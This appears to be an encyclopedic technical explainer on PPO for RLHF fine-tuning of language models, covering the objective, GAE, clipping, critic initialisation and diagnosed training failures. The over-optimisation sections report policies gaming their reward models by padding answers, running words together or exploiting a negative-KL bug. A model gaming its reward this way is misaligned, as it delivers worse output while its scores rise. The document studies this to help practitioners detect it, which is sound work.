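# Training instability and implementation sensitivity of PPO in language-model fine-tuning

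## How does PPO fine-tune a language model?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes a model's better-scoring actions more probable while limiting how far each update can move the model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became the usual optimiser for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to maximise a reward learned from human preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used PPO to make InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. Their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

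PPO also has a reputation for failing when small settings are wrong. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, described it as sensitive to hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) and wrote that the cost of trial and error kept many groups from attempting RLHF. Other researchers then proposed simpler methods that learn from ranked or scored responses, and reported that these matched or beat PPO. Those results could reflect a weakness in the algorithm or badly tuned PPO baselines. Which explanation is right also matters for newer algorithms that reuse much of PPO. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes several, including GRPO and GSPO, that drop PPO's value function but keep a form of its probability ratio.

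### Four models in memory

RLHF usually has three stages. First, people write examples of good answers, and supervised fine-tuning on these produces the SFT model. Second, people compare answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The third stage is PPO, which needs four networks at once.

| Model | What it computes | What it starts as | Does PPO change it? |
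|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A probability for each possible next token | The SFT model | Yes |
| Reference model | The same, as a fixed point of comparison | A copy of the SFT model | No |
| Reward model | One score for a whole response | A language model with a single-number output, trained on human comparisons | No |
| Value function (critic) | At each token, the total reward still to come | Usually the reward model | Yes |

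The arrangement goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where the policy began as a copy of the base language model and was penalized for moving away from it. The four networks need not be the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model and 6-billion-parameter value function for all their policies, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters. Their 175-billion-parameter reward models had trained less stably, which made them poor starting points for a value function. The value function conventionally starts from the reward model, but some teams start it from the SFT model instead.

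One property of the reward model matters for everything downstream. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, its training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives to response $y$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. Adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged, so the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary.

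### Each token is an action

In reinforcement learning for a language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives that token the probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. The next state is just the current state with that token appended. The episode ends when the policy produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit, which for InstructGPT was about 1,000 tokens.

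PPO tries to maximise the reward model's score minus a charge for drifting from the reference model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Here $D$ is the set of training prompts, $y$ is a response sampled from the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The average of the logarithm over sampled responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Ouyang and colleagues held it at 0.02, while some implementations adjust it during training. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score rises while the quality people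 care about falls. According to Zheng and colleagues, the penalty should help because it keeps responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on and discourages the policy from settling early on a single way of answering.

The two parts of the objective arrive at different times. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token, and PPO can charge the penalty token by token. The reward model, on the other hand, scores the finished response. For a response of $T$ tokens, the reward at token $t$ is therefore

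$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ denotes the policy's parameters when it sampled the response. A single token's penalty can be negative, which makes it a small bonus: this happens whenever the policy gives the sampled token less probability than the reference model does. Only the average over many samples has to be positive or zero.

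Ouyang and colleagues also mixed pretraining updates into most of their PPO runs to keep the model's performance on public language benchmarks from dropping. Unless they specify otherwise, the models they call InstructGPT were trained this way.

### Spreading one score over many tokens

A response may contain hundreds of tokens but receive only one score. PPO therefore uses an advantage for each token, which measures how much better the sampled token turned out than the value function predicted. Giving every token the response's score would be simpler, but it would penalize good tokens in bad responses. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one.

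To estimate advantages, PPO uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for teaching simulated robots to walk. It starts from the surprise at a single step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the value function's prediction of the reward still to come, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. If the prediction rises after a token, or a reward arrives that the critic had not expected, $\delta_t$ is positive. After the last token there is nothing more to earn, so $V(s_{T+1}) = 0$. The advantage estimate adds up the surprises from token $t$ onwards, with weights that shrink with distance:

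$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is just $\delta_t$, which has little random noise but is biased by any error in the critic's next prediction. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward actually received from token $t$ on, minus $V(s_t)$. That estimate gives the right update on average even if the critic is bad, but it is noisy because it depends on every later token. The 2015 paper treats bias as more dangerous than noise, because more samples average noise away, whereas a biased estimate can prevent convergence however much data there is.

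According to Lambert, $\lambda = 0.95$ is a common default for language models, and $\gamma$ is almost always set to 1, which means no discount. The reward model scores the response as a whole, so there is no principled reason to give its early tokens less credit.

### One response worked by hand

Take a three-token response from the first batch of training. The policy and the reference model are still identical, so every KL penalty is zero. The reward model gives the response a score of 1, and the critic's predictions before the three tokens are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the surprises are

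- $\delta_1 = 0 + 0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$
- $\delta_2 = 0 + 0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3$
- $\delta_3 = 1 + 0 - 0.7 = 0.3$

It is easiest to compute the advantages backwards, since each equals its own surprise plus 0.95 times the advantage that follows:

- $\hat{A}_3 = 0.3$
- $\hat{A}_2 = 0.3 + 0.95 \times 0.3 = 0.585$
- $\hat{A}_1 = 0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.585 \approx 0.756$

The first token has the smallest surprise but the largest advantage, because its advantage also includes the improvements that came after it. All three advantages are positive, so the update will make all three tokens more likely.

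The smaller $\lambda$ is, the more an error by the critic distorts the advantage of the preceding token. Suppose the critic had predicted 0.9 before the third token instead of 0.7. The third token's advantage would fall from 0.3 to 0.1 whatever the value of $\lambda$. The second token's advantage would stay the same if $\lambda = 1$, rise from 0.585 to 0.595 if $\lambda = 0.95$, and rise from 0.3 to 0.5 if $\lambda = 0$. Any increase is undeserved credit for leading to a state that the critic overestimated.

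With a factor of 0.95 per token, the weight falls only slightly over three tokens, but over 100 tokens it falls to $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. In a long response, the surprise at the end therefore has almost no effect on the early tokens, whose updates depend almost entirely on changes in the critic's predictions.

The KL penalty also enters the advantage calculation. Suppose that later in training the policy gives the second token a probability of 0.30 where the reference model gives 0.15. With $\beta = 0.02$, the penalty is $0.02 \times \log 2 \approx 0.014$. If the critic's predictions stay the same, the second advantage drops from 0.585 to 0.571, and the first from 0.756 to 0.743. With $\beta = 0.2$, the second advantage would be 0.446. Even when the coefficient has little effect on one token, the penalties can add up over a long response because they apply at every token, while the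 score is added only once.

The critic learns from the same response. Its target at each token is the advantage plus its old prediction, $\hat{R}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$, and its loss is the squared error

$$L_{\text{value}}(\psi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\big(V_\psi(s_t) - \hat{R}_t\big)^2\right],$$

where $\psi$ stands for the value function's parameters and the average runs over the sampled tokens. In the example the targets are about 0.956, 0.985 and 1. The next update pulls all three predictions upwards, the first one hardest.

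### What the clip does

Sampling text from a large model is slow, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. PPO corrects for this with a probability ratio,

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\text{probability of token } a_t \text{ under the current policy } \pi_\theta}{\text{probability of token } a_t \text{ under the policy that sampled it}},$$

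which equals 1 before the first step and grows as the token becomes more likely. Multiplying the ratio by the advantage gives an objective that stays valid for small changes. Left alone, it rewards large ones, and Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps on the same data often led to destructively large updates. Their remedy was the clipped loss

$$L_{\text{policy}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right].$$

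The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range $[1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon]$ with the nearer endpoint. The minus sign turns an objective to maximise into a loss to minimise.

Suppose the policy gave the second token from the earlier example, whose advantage is 0.585, a probability of 0.30 when it sampled the response. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clip takes effect once that probability passes 0.36. If a few gradient steps raise it to 0.39, the ratio is 1.3. The unclipped term is $1.3 \times 0.585 = 0.761$ and the clipped term is $1.2 \times 0.585 = 0.702$, so the objective uses the smaller value, 0.702. Small changes in the probability don't change this value, so its gradient is zero and the token's term no longer raises the token's probability.

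Suppose the steps had instead moved the probability the wrong way, to 0.21, a ratio of 0.7. The unclipped term is 0.410 and the clipped term is 0.468. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still has a gradient, so the update pushes the probability back up. Clipping removes a token's gradient only when the policy has already moved far enough in the desired direction. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient vanishes once the ratio falls below 0.8 and stays active at any ratio above that.

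Clipping limits the ratio only loosely. All tokens share the same network, so the gradients of other tokens can push a token's ratio well past 1.2 after its own gradient has vanished. The clip also applies to movement since the current batch was sampled, while the KL penalty in the reward measures total movement from the fixed SFT model. A run can therefore stay inside the clip range at every step and still end up far from the SFT model.

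The value $\varepsilon = 0.2$ comes from the 2017 experiments. Schulman and colleagues ran each variant on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. With neither a clip nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, lowered by one task where training left the policy worse than random. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so although the results are strong evidence for using some limit, they are only weak evidence about which limit is best for a language model. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless used 0.2 for InstructGPT.

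The 2017 paper also gives an objective for networks in which the policy and the value function share parameters. It combines the policy objective with a value loss and an entropy bonus, each with its own coefficient. The entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its choice of actions random. The robotics experiments used neither shared parameters nor the bonus. In RLHF, the value function, or critic, is usually a separate network, often with its own learning rate.

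### Batches, minibatches and repeated passes

One round of PPO on a language model runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and let the policy write a response to each. Store the probability it gave to every token.
2. Score each response with the reward model, and compute the per-token KL penalties from the reference model's probabilities.
3. Run the critic over the responses, then compute advantages and value targets with GAE.
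4. Shuffle the batch, split it into minibatches, and take a gradient step on the policy and value losses for each one. Repeat for further passes over the batch if desired.
5. Discard the batch and start again with the updated policy.

The stored probabilities and the advantages stay fixed throughout step 4, while the policy changes. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 responses into 8 minibatches of 64 and made a single pass over them. The policy was therefore still the one that wrote the responses when training on the first minibatch began, and it had been updated seven times by the start of the eighth. The full run covered 256,000 responses, or about 500 rounds and 4,000 gradient steps. There were about 31,000 distinct prompts, so each came up about eight times, with a fresh response each time. Zheng and colleagues sampled 128 responses at a time and trained on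 them in minibatches of 32, or four per pass.

Lambert says that one to four gradient steps per batch is common. With only one step, the ratio is always 1, the clip never takes effect, and PPO reduces to an ordinary policy gradient with a learned critic. Two teams that both report using PPO with a clip of 0.2 may therefore be running quite different algorithms if one reuses its samples more than the other.

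### Where failures enter the loop

Trouble can start during sampling, because PPO learns only from tokens that the policy produces. If the policy puts nearly all its probability on one continuation, which is called entropy collapse, the responses come out alike and PPO has little to compare. Numerical precision also first matters during sampling, because many systems generate text with one program and train with another. Lambert notes that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. If an implementation takes the old probabilities straight from the sampling program, the ratio differs from 1 before any gradient step, and the clip acts partly on rounding error.

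The reward model scores each response, but its scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data. Responses cut off at the length limit are one example, and Lambert recommends scoring only responses that end properly and giving the rest a fixed penalty. The scale of the scores also matters, because doubling every score shifts the balance between reward and KL penalty exactly as halving $\beta$ would. A $\beta$ that works with one reward model can therefore be far too weak or too strong with another, which makes reward normalisation and $\beta$ hard to tune separately.

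The critic's errors pass into the advantages through $\delta_t$, as in the example where an overestimate gave the second token undeserved credit. Many implementations then whiten the advantages, rescaling them to unit variance and usually subtracting the mean. If the three-token response were whitened alone, subtracting the mean of 0.547 would change the third token's advantage from 0.3 to −0.247, and the update would lower the probability of a token that did better than the critic's estimate. In a real batch, the same mean is subtracted from the advantages of many thousands of tokens.

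How much each token counts in the gradient step depends on how the code averages the loss. If it averages within each response first, a token in a four-token response has 1.75 times the weight of a token in a seven-token response. Averaging over all tokens in the batch gives them equal weight. Some implementations called PPO use the first method, and others use the second.

A fault at any of these points also affects the next round, because the updated policy generates the next batch of responses. The critic then has to predict rewards for kinds of responses it has not yet been trained on.

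## What does a failing PPO run look like?

Researchers use "collapse" and "instability" for two different outcomes. In an optimiser breakdown, the updates stop improving the objective. The reward crashes, the gradients spike or vanish, or the output degenerates. In over-optimisation, the updates improve the objective, but the policy earns its rising reward by exploiting errors in the reward model. A breakdown usually shows in the training curves within a few steps. During over-optimisation the curves can look excellent, because they plot the reward model's score, which the policy has learned to inflate. A smaller learning rate or a bug fix may cure a breakdown, but a better optimiser can make over-optimisation worse.

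### When the optimiser breaks down

Some of the most detailed records of training breakdowns come from recent work on coding and research tasks rather than from PPO on human preferences. *LEGO-RL* (2026) trains coding agents that work on each task over many turns, and documents one run that stopped learning at step 17.

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.351 | 0.050 |
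| Response length (tokens) | 12,170 | 2,276 |
| Policy entropy | 0.134 | 0.230 |
| KL term of the loss | 0.0046 | 0.130 |
| Gradient norm | 0.31 | 0.034 |

Between steps 17 and 25, the average number of turns per task fell from nine to one, so the policy was giving up almost immediately. Validation reward also fell, which rules out a fault in the training measurement. The table shows a tenfold drop in the gradient norm, but the norm had no clear trend over the whole run, and the analysis treated the drop as noise.

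*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a run that collapsed after a single update. The run used GRPO, which computes advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt. At step 20 the policy loss jumped to −0.37, nearly six times the worst value in the previous stage of training. From the next step on, the policy loss was exactly zero and the gradient norm fell from about 0.15 to 0.003. This would happen if all responses to a prompt got the same score, because their advantages would then be zero. Only the KL penalty still affected the policy, pulling it back towards the reference model. The KL loss ended at 0.055, the lowest final value of the five training stages, so judging by KL loss alone would have made the failed run look the healthiest.

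*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) defines a run as collapsing at a given step if, within the next 50 gradient steps, its reward falls below half its value at that step and stays there for at least 10 steps in a row. This definition makes it possible to count collapses consistently, but it misses over-optimised runs whose reward keeps rising.

### When the policy exploits the reward model

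Zheng and colleagues documented over-optimisation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinese-language model in 2023. They trained the reward model on 30,000 comparisons by hired annotators, then ran plain PPO on prompts drawn from 20,000 that tested helpfulness and 8,000 that tested harmlessness. Humans and GPT-4 judged the results, including how often the policy's responses beat the SFT model's.

The training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, while the judged quality fell. The warning signs were a growing KL divergence from the reference model, uniformly longer responses, and a drop in the responses' perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so a low value on the model's own text suggests that it has settled into a fixed pattern. The distribution of reward scores on a fixed set of validation prompts kept the same shape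 while training was stable, then developed a long tail, which an average reward would hide.

The reward model is a plausible cause of the greater length. Zheng and colleagues looked at the Chinese test pairs where its scores conflicted most with the annotators' choices, and found that the response it scored higher was notably longer and often contained made-up facts. A policy trained against such a model can gain reward by padding its answers.

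Zheng and colleagues found these warning signs by comparing good runs with bad ones after the fact, which doesn't show how well the signs would predict a new failure. All the PPO variants they tried, including the stable ones, showed similar changes in length and perplexity early in training. The experiments covered one model size, mostly on a subset of the data.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) provide a second case, with more runs, in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They reproduced an earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, using open language models from the Pythia family with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At each size, they trained the SFT model, the reward model and the policy with four random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as data order and sampled tokens. They used a single learning rate throughout, without tuning it.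 In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the best 6.9B model's summaries beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

Two of the 1B runs failed. Their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85, and their training reward was higher than that of the other runs even after subtracting the KL penalty. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run its words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

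With the KL coefficient of 0.05 that Huang and colleagues used, divergences of 50 and 85 subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward. The reward model evidently overscored this text by more than that. Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a divergence of 85 means at least 1.6 per token. The policy therefore gave each sampled token, on (geometric) average, about five times the probability that the reference model gave it.

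Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation based on this work, says the reward after the KL penalty should keep rising if training works as intended. Both failed runs would pass that test. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* also recommends keeping the KL divergence between 0 and 10, a check that would have caught both failures.

The 1B reward model was unreliable from the start. It agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than chance, while the 2.8B model agreed on 73% and the 6.9B model on 77%. Some of the low win rate may therefore reflect disagreement between the reward model and the judge, but missing spaces are a defect regardless of the judge.

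Garbled text can thus come from an optimiser that is working. *SWE-OPD* (2026) reports something similar in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. One student's output became severely repetitive while its training loss kept falling overall. Telling the two failures apart requires reading the samples alongside the objective. If the text degenerates as the reward crashes, the optimiser is the more likely cause, but if the reward is still climbing, the more likely cause is the reward model.

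### What a negative KL estimate means

The true KL divergence is never negative, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes that the usual estimate, an average of log-ratios over sampled responses, can fall below zero by chance. Small negative values are normal at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are nearly identical. A large or persistent negative value usually means the tokens were sampled from a different distribution than the one whose probabilities the code uses.

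A minimum response length can make the KL estimate negative. *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, describes a case where the generation program blocks the end-of-sequence token until the response is long enough. The policy can then put almost all its probability on the blocked token and leave very little for the tokens that can be sampled. Suppose the reference model gives the sampled token a probability of 0.2 and the policy gives it 0.004. The log-ratio is $\log(0.004/0.2) \approx -3.9$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty becomes a bonus of about 0.2. Over 20 such tokens, the policy gains 3.9 points regardless of the response's quality. For comparison, the reward model gave one of Huang and colleagues' example summaries a total score of 4.5.

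Hugging Face warns that exploiting this bug may be easier for a policy than learning the real task. Top-k sampling, which restricts each choice to the k most probable tokens, can also make the KL estimate negative. The recommended fix is to sample from the policy's full distribution, with no minimum length and no top-k or similar cut-off.

In one extreme case, described in the forum post *Unstable PPO training*, the user's software reported a KL estimate of −5,529.82 and an average probability ratio of about 2.4 quadrillion. The ratio should stay near 1. At $\beta = 0.05$, that KL estimate would add 276 points to the reward. The post doesn't establish the cause, but reward curves from such a run can't be meaningfully interpreted.

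Some code avoids negative KL estimates by using a different estimator. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) averages half the square of the log-ratio, because the simple estimator is noisy and can go negative. But squaring also removes the minus sign that would have revealed a sampling fault.

### Why one seed cannot establish stability

Someone who had trained just one of Huang and colleagues' four 1B policies could have concluded either that the recipe works or that it fails, depending on the seed. One success says very little about how often a recipe fails. If $n$ runs all succeed, the failure rates that remain plausible at the usual 95% level extend up to

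$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If no runs fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 95% after one run, 63% after three and 53% after four. It falls below 10% only after 29 runs. Huang and colleagues described over-optimisation only at 1B, but four runs at each larger size are too few to rule out a substantial risk there.

Each seed also had its own SFT model and reward model, so the two failures may have started in the reward models rather than in PPO's sampling. The 1B reward models' accuracy on human comparisons showed little sign of a problem, averaging 62.8% with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points between seeds. Hugging Face later ran PPO with a 1B SFT model and reward model from the same project, and GPT-4o mini preferred the resulting summaries 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the SFT model. The judge was different, but the result suggests that the runs did not fail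 just because the models were small.

Repeated runs can look similar when none of them fails. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with three seeds per setting and found standard deviations of about half a percentage point or less at 32 billion parameters, and 0.7 to 1 point at 7 billion. These figures are good evidence that the differences between the paper's settings are real, but much weaker evidence about the chance that a fourth run would collapse.

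A small test set also adds noise. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs on one or a few GPUs, describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 examples to 500. For a model that succeeds about half the time, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 examples and 2 points with 500.

### What practitioners watch in long-response training

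Since 2025, much of the published work has trained models to reason at length on mathematics or code, often with GRPO or a related method. A program usually checks the answer, so there is no learned reward model to exploit, but a rising reward can still mislead. In *DAPO* (2025), Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. They found that final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy, which they attributed to overfitting. Verma mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

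Yu and colleagues track response length, reward, entropy and the average probability of the generated tokens. They read length together with validation accuracy, which is sensible because length alone does not show whether a run is failing. Longer responses accompanied over-optimisation in Zheng and colleagues' runs, while the collapsed *LEGO-RL* run produced much shorter ones. In *JustRL* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably for 4,000 steps as its responses shrank from 7,000–8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000. Its reward rose from −0.6 to 0.4, and its entropy fluctuated between 1.0 and 1.6 late in training without trending up or down.

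A sudden change in response length is more informative than whether the length rises or falls. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats a surge in average length as an early warning and starts cutting the learning rate in response. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) recommends watching the truncation rate, the share of responses cut off at the length limit. Its unstable runs often had fluctuating or rising truncation rates.

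KL thresholds are also harder to reuse when responses are long. A KL divergence summed over tokens tends to grow with length, so a limit of 10 that suits a 50-token summary may be far too strict for a 10,000-token solution. Some programs report a per-token average instead, and many also log the divergence between successive policies.

A newer measurement compares the program that generates text with the one that trains the model. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) divide the probability that the training program gives each token by the probability from the generation program, using the same weights, and take the standard deviation of this ratio over all tokens in a step. It would be zero if the programs agreed perfectly. Dong and colleagues argue that the mismatch biases the objective itself, which makes the two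 kinds of failure harder to tell apart, because the optimiser may be working correctly on an objective that numerical error has altered.

Averages can miss this problem because a few tokens may cause most of the damage. *LongCat-Next* (2026) therefore counts the responses in which the two programs' probabilities differ by more than 0.4 on at least one token. In those responses, the probabilities of the other tokens typically differed by about 0.001. The count rose with entropy and the gradient norm as training became unstable.

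*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods by their accuracy on held-out problems at the final checkpoint, a rule fixed before the runs began, with three seeds per method. Its training records also show that stable curves are not enough to establish that a run is learning well. The methods with the highest training reward reached about 0.86 with peak gradient norms below 4, while two others had peak gradient norms of 29 and 70 and reached lower rewards. The uncorrected method's entropy and response length stayed close to their starting values, but its reward stayed near 0.74.

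## How does the value function destabilise training?

How much damage a wrong prediction by the critic does depends on the GAE parameter $\lambda$. Below 1, the critic's errors bias the advantages. At $\lambda = 1$, the only prediction left in a token's advantage is $V(s_t)$, which is the same whichever token the policy picks next. Its average effect on the policy gradient is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[V(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\big] = V(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = 0,$$

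since the probabilities of all possible tokens always add up to 1. A bad critic then adds noise but no bias.

The noise can still ruin a run. Researchers track it with explained variance,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}\big[\hat{R}_t - V(s_t)\big]}{\text{Var}\big[\hat{R}_t\big]},$$

where $\hat{R}_t$ is the critic's target at token $t$. At $\lambda = 1$ this is just the reward earned from that token on. A perfect critic has an explained variance of 1, a constant guess has 0, and there is no lower limit. Below zero, subtracting the critic's predictions makes the advantages noisier than subtracting nothing.

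### Four ways to start a critic

The critic is a language model whose last layer, the head, outputs one number instead of token probabilities. Teams have initialised the critic in four ways.

| Starting point | First predictions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT weights, new random head | Random numbers, larger if the head's weights are larger | Knows nothing about rewards |
| SFT weights, head set to zero | Zero at every token | Knows nothing about rewards, and the first update changes only the head |
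| Reward-model weights | The score the reward model would give if the text stopped there | Training never covered unfinished text |
| Any of these, followed by warm-up | The average final reward of the starting policy | Needs extra samples, and goes out of date as the policy changes |

A value head that outputs zero is harmless only at $\lambda = 1$, where every token gets the response's reward as its advantage. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward's weight shrinks so quickly with distance from the end of the response that the policy learns almost entirely from the last few dozen tokens.

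Two groups compared ways to initialise the critic in 2023 and seemed to disagree. In preliminary experiments for *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that uses language models as stand-ins for human annotators, initialising the critic from the reward model "worked much better" than initialising it from the SFT model. *AlpacaFarm* gives no numbers for this comparison, which was based on the reward model's own score, a measure that over-optimisation can inflate.

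Zheng and colleagues found that both starting points for the critic led to similar results and differed only in numerical stability early on. They also trained the critic alone, until its loss approached zero, before the first policy update. This made training steadier, and they recommended it instead of the usual learning-rate warm-up. Their final recipe, PPO-max, initialises the critic from the reward model and then pre-trains it.

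The two results conflict less than they appear to. *AlpacaFarm*'s PPO runs lasted 390 steps but typically peaked very early, so a critic that started with better predictions had an advantage before the peak. Zheng and colleagues made their comparison on top of PPO-max, which normalises and clips the rewards. A critic copied from the reward model then starts with predictions on the wrong scale and may lose much of its advantage. Both results are consistent with the idea that the critic's initialisation matters until its predictions fit the current policy. When responses are a few hundred tokens long, training can usually get through that period without collapsing.

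### Why a reward model misjudges unfinished text

The reward model's training loss uses only the score of a complete response. The network also outputs a number at every earlier token, but training does not make those numbers meaningful. Even a sensible score for a fragment would not work as a value prediction, which should estimate the reward the policy will eventually receive. Half a proof is a poor answer, but its predicted value should be high if the policy usually finishes such proofs correctly.

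Huang and colleagues printed the scores that a 1-billion-parameter reward model gave after each token of one response, which ends "leave me alone?". The first six scores are between −7.04 and −4.47, and the last five are −4.63, −3.93, −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65. Only the final score, given after the end-of-sequence token, counts as the reward.

If the critic starts as an exact copy of this reward model and we ignore the KL penalty, the word "alone" raises the prediction from −3.93 to −1.83, a surprise of 2.10. The question mark adds another 2.07, and the end-of-sequence token 0.41. "Alone" and the question mark make the sentence look finished, and each gets a surprise more than three times the response's whole reward. At $\lambda = 1$ such errors cancel on average, but at any lower value the policy gets undeserved credit for making its text look complete.

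The error also builds up towards the start of the response. If the prediction rises by a constant amount $c$ with each token, a token with $n$ such rises ahead of it, counting its own, gets an undeserved advantage of

$$c\,\big(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{n-1}\big) = c\,\frac{1-\lambda^n}{1-\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.95$, this is $c$ for the last such token, $8.0c$ for the tenth from the end and $19.9c$ for the hundredth, so early tokens look better than late ones regardless of which tokens they are.

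### How PPO collapsed on long reasoning

This bias made training collapse when models began to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. A program checked each answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The baseline followed the common practice of initialising the critic from a reward model and setting $\lambda = 0.95$. Soon after training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students.

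The checker looked only at the answer, so it did not obviously favour short responses. Yuan and colleagues plotted the critic's output by position. Its predictions were lower at early tokens and the advantages there were higher, as the sum above implies. They concluded that this biased the policy towards early tokens and so shortened its responses. Training the critic before the policy removed both the positional bias and the shortening, which is good evidence that the critic caused the problem. They did not separately test how the bias shortens responses, but one plausible explanation is that text that looks finished gets undeserved credit.

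A second fault keeps the critic from correcting itself. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward reaches a token 100 steps earlier with a weight of only $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. At 10 steps the weight is 60%, at 50 steps it is 7.7%, and at 500 steps it is less than a hundred-billionth. The same weights govern what the critic learns. With no KL penalty, its target for token $t$ works out as

$$\hat{R}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1}\, V(s_{t+l}) + \lambda^{T-t} R,$$

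where $R$ is the final reward. For a token 100 steps from the end, 99.4% of the target consists of the critic's own later predictions. If those are wrong, the critic trains on its own mistakes, and the correction has to work its way back from the end of the response over many updates.

Yuan and colleagues proposed two fixes and called the result VC-PPO, for value-calibrated PPO:

- **Value pretraining.** They froze the policy, sampled responses from it and trained the critic on the rewards those responses actually earned. Only then did they start updating the policy.
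- **Decoupled GAE.** They set $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets, so that the final reward reaches every token in full, and kept a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages.

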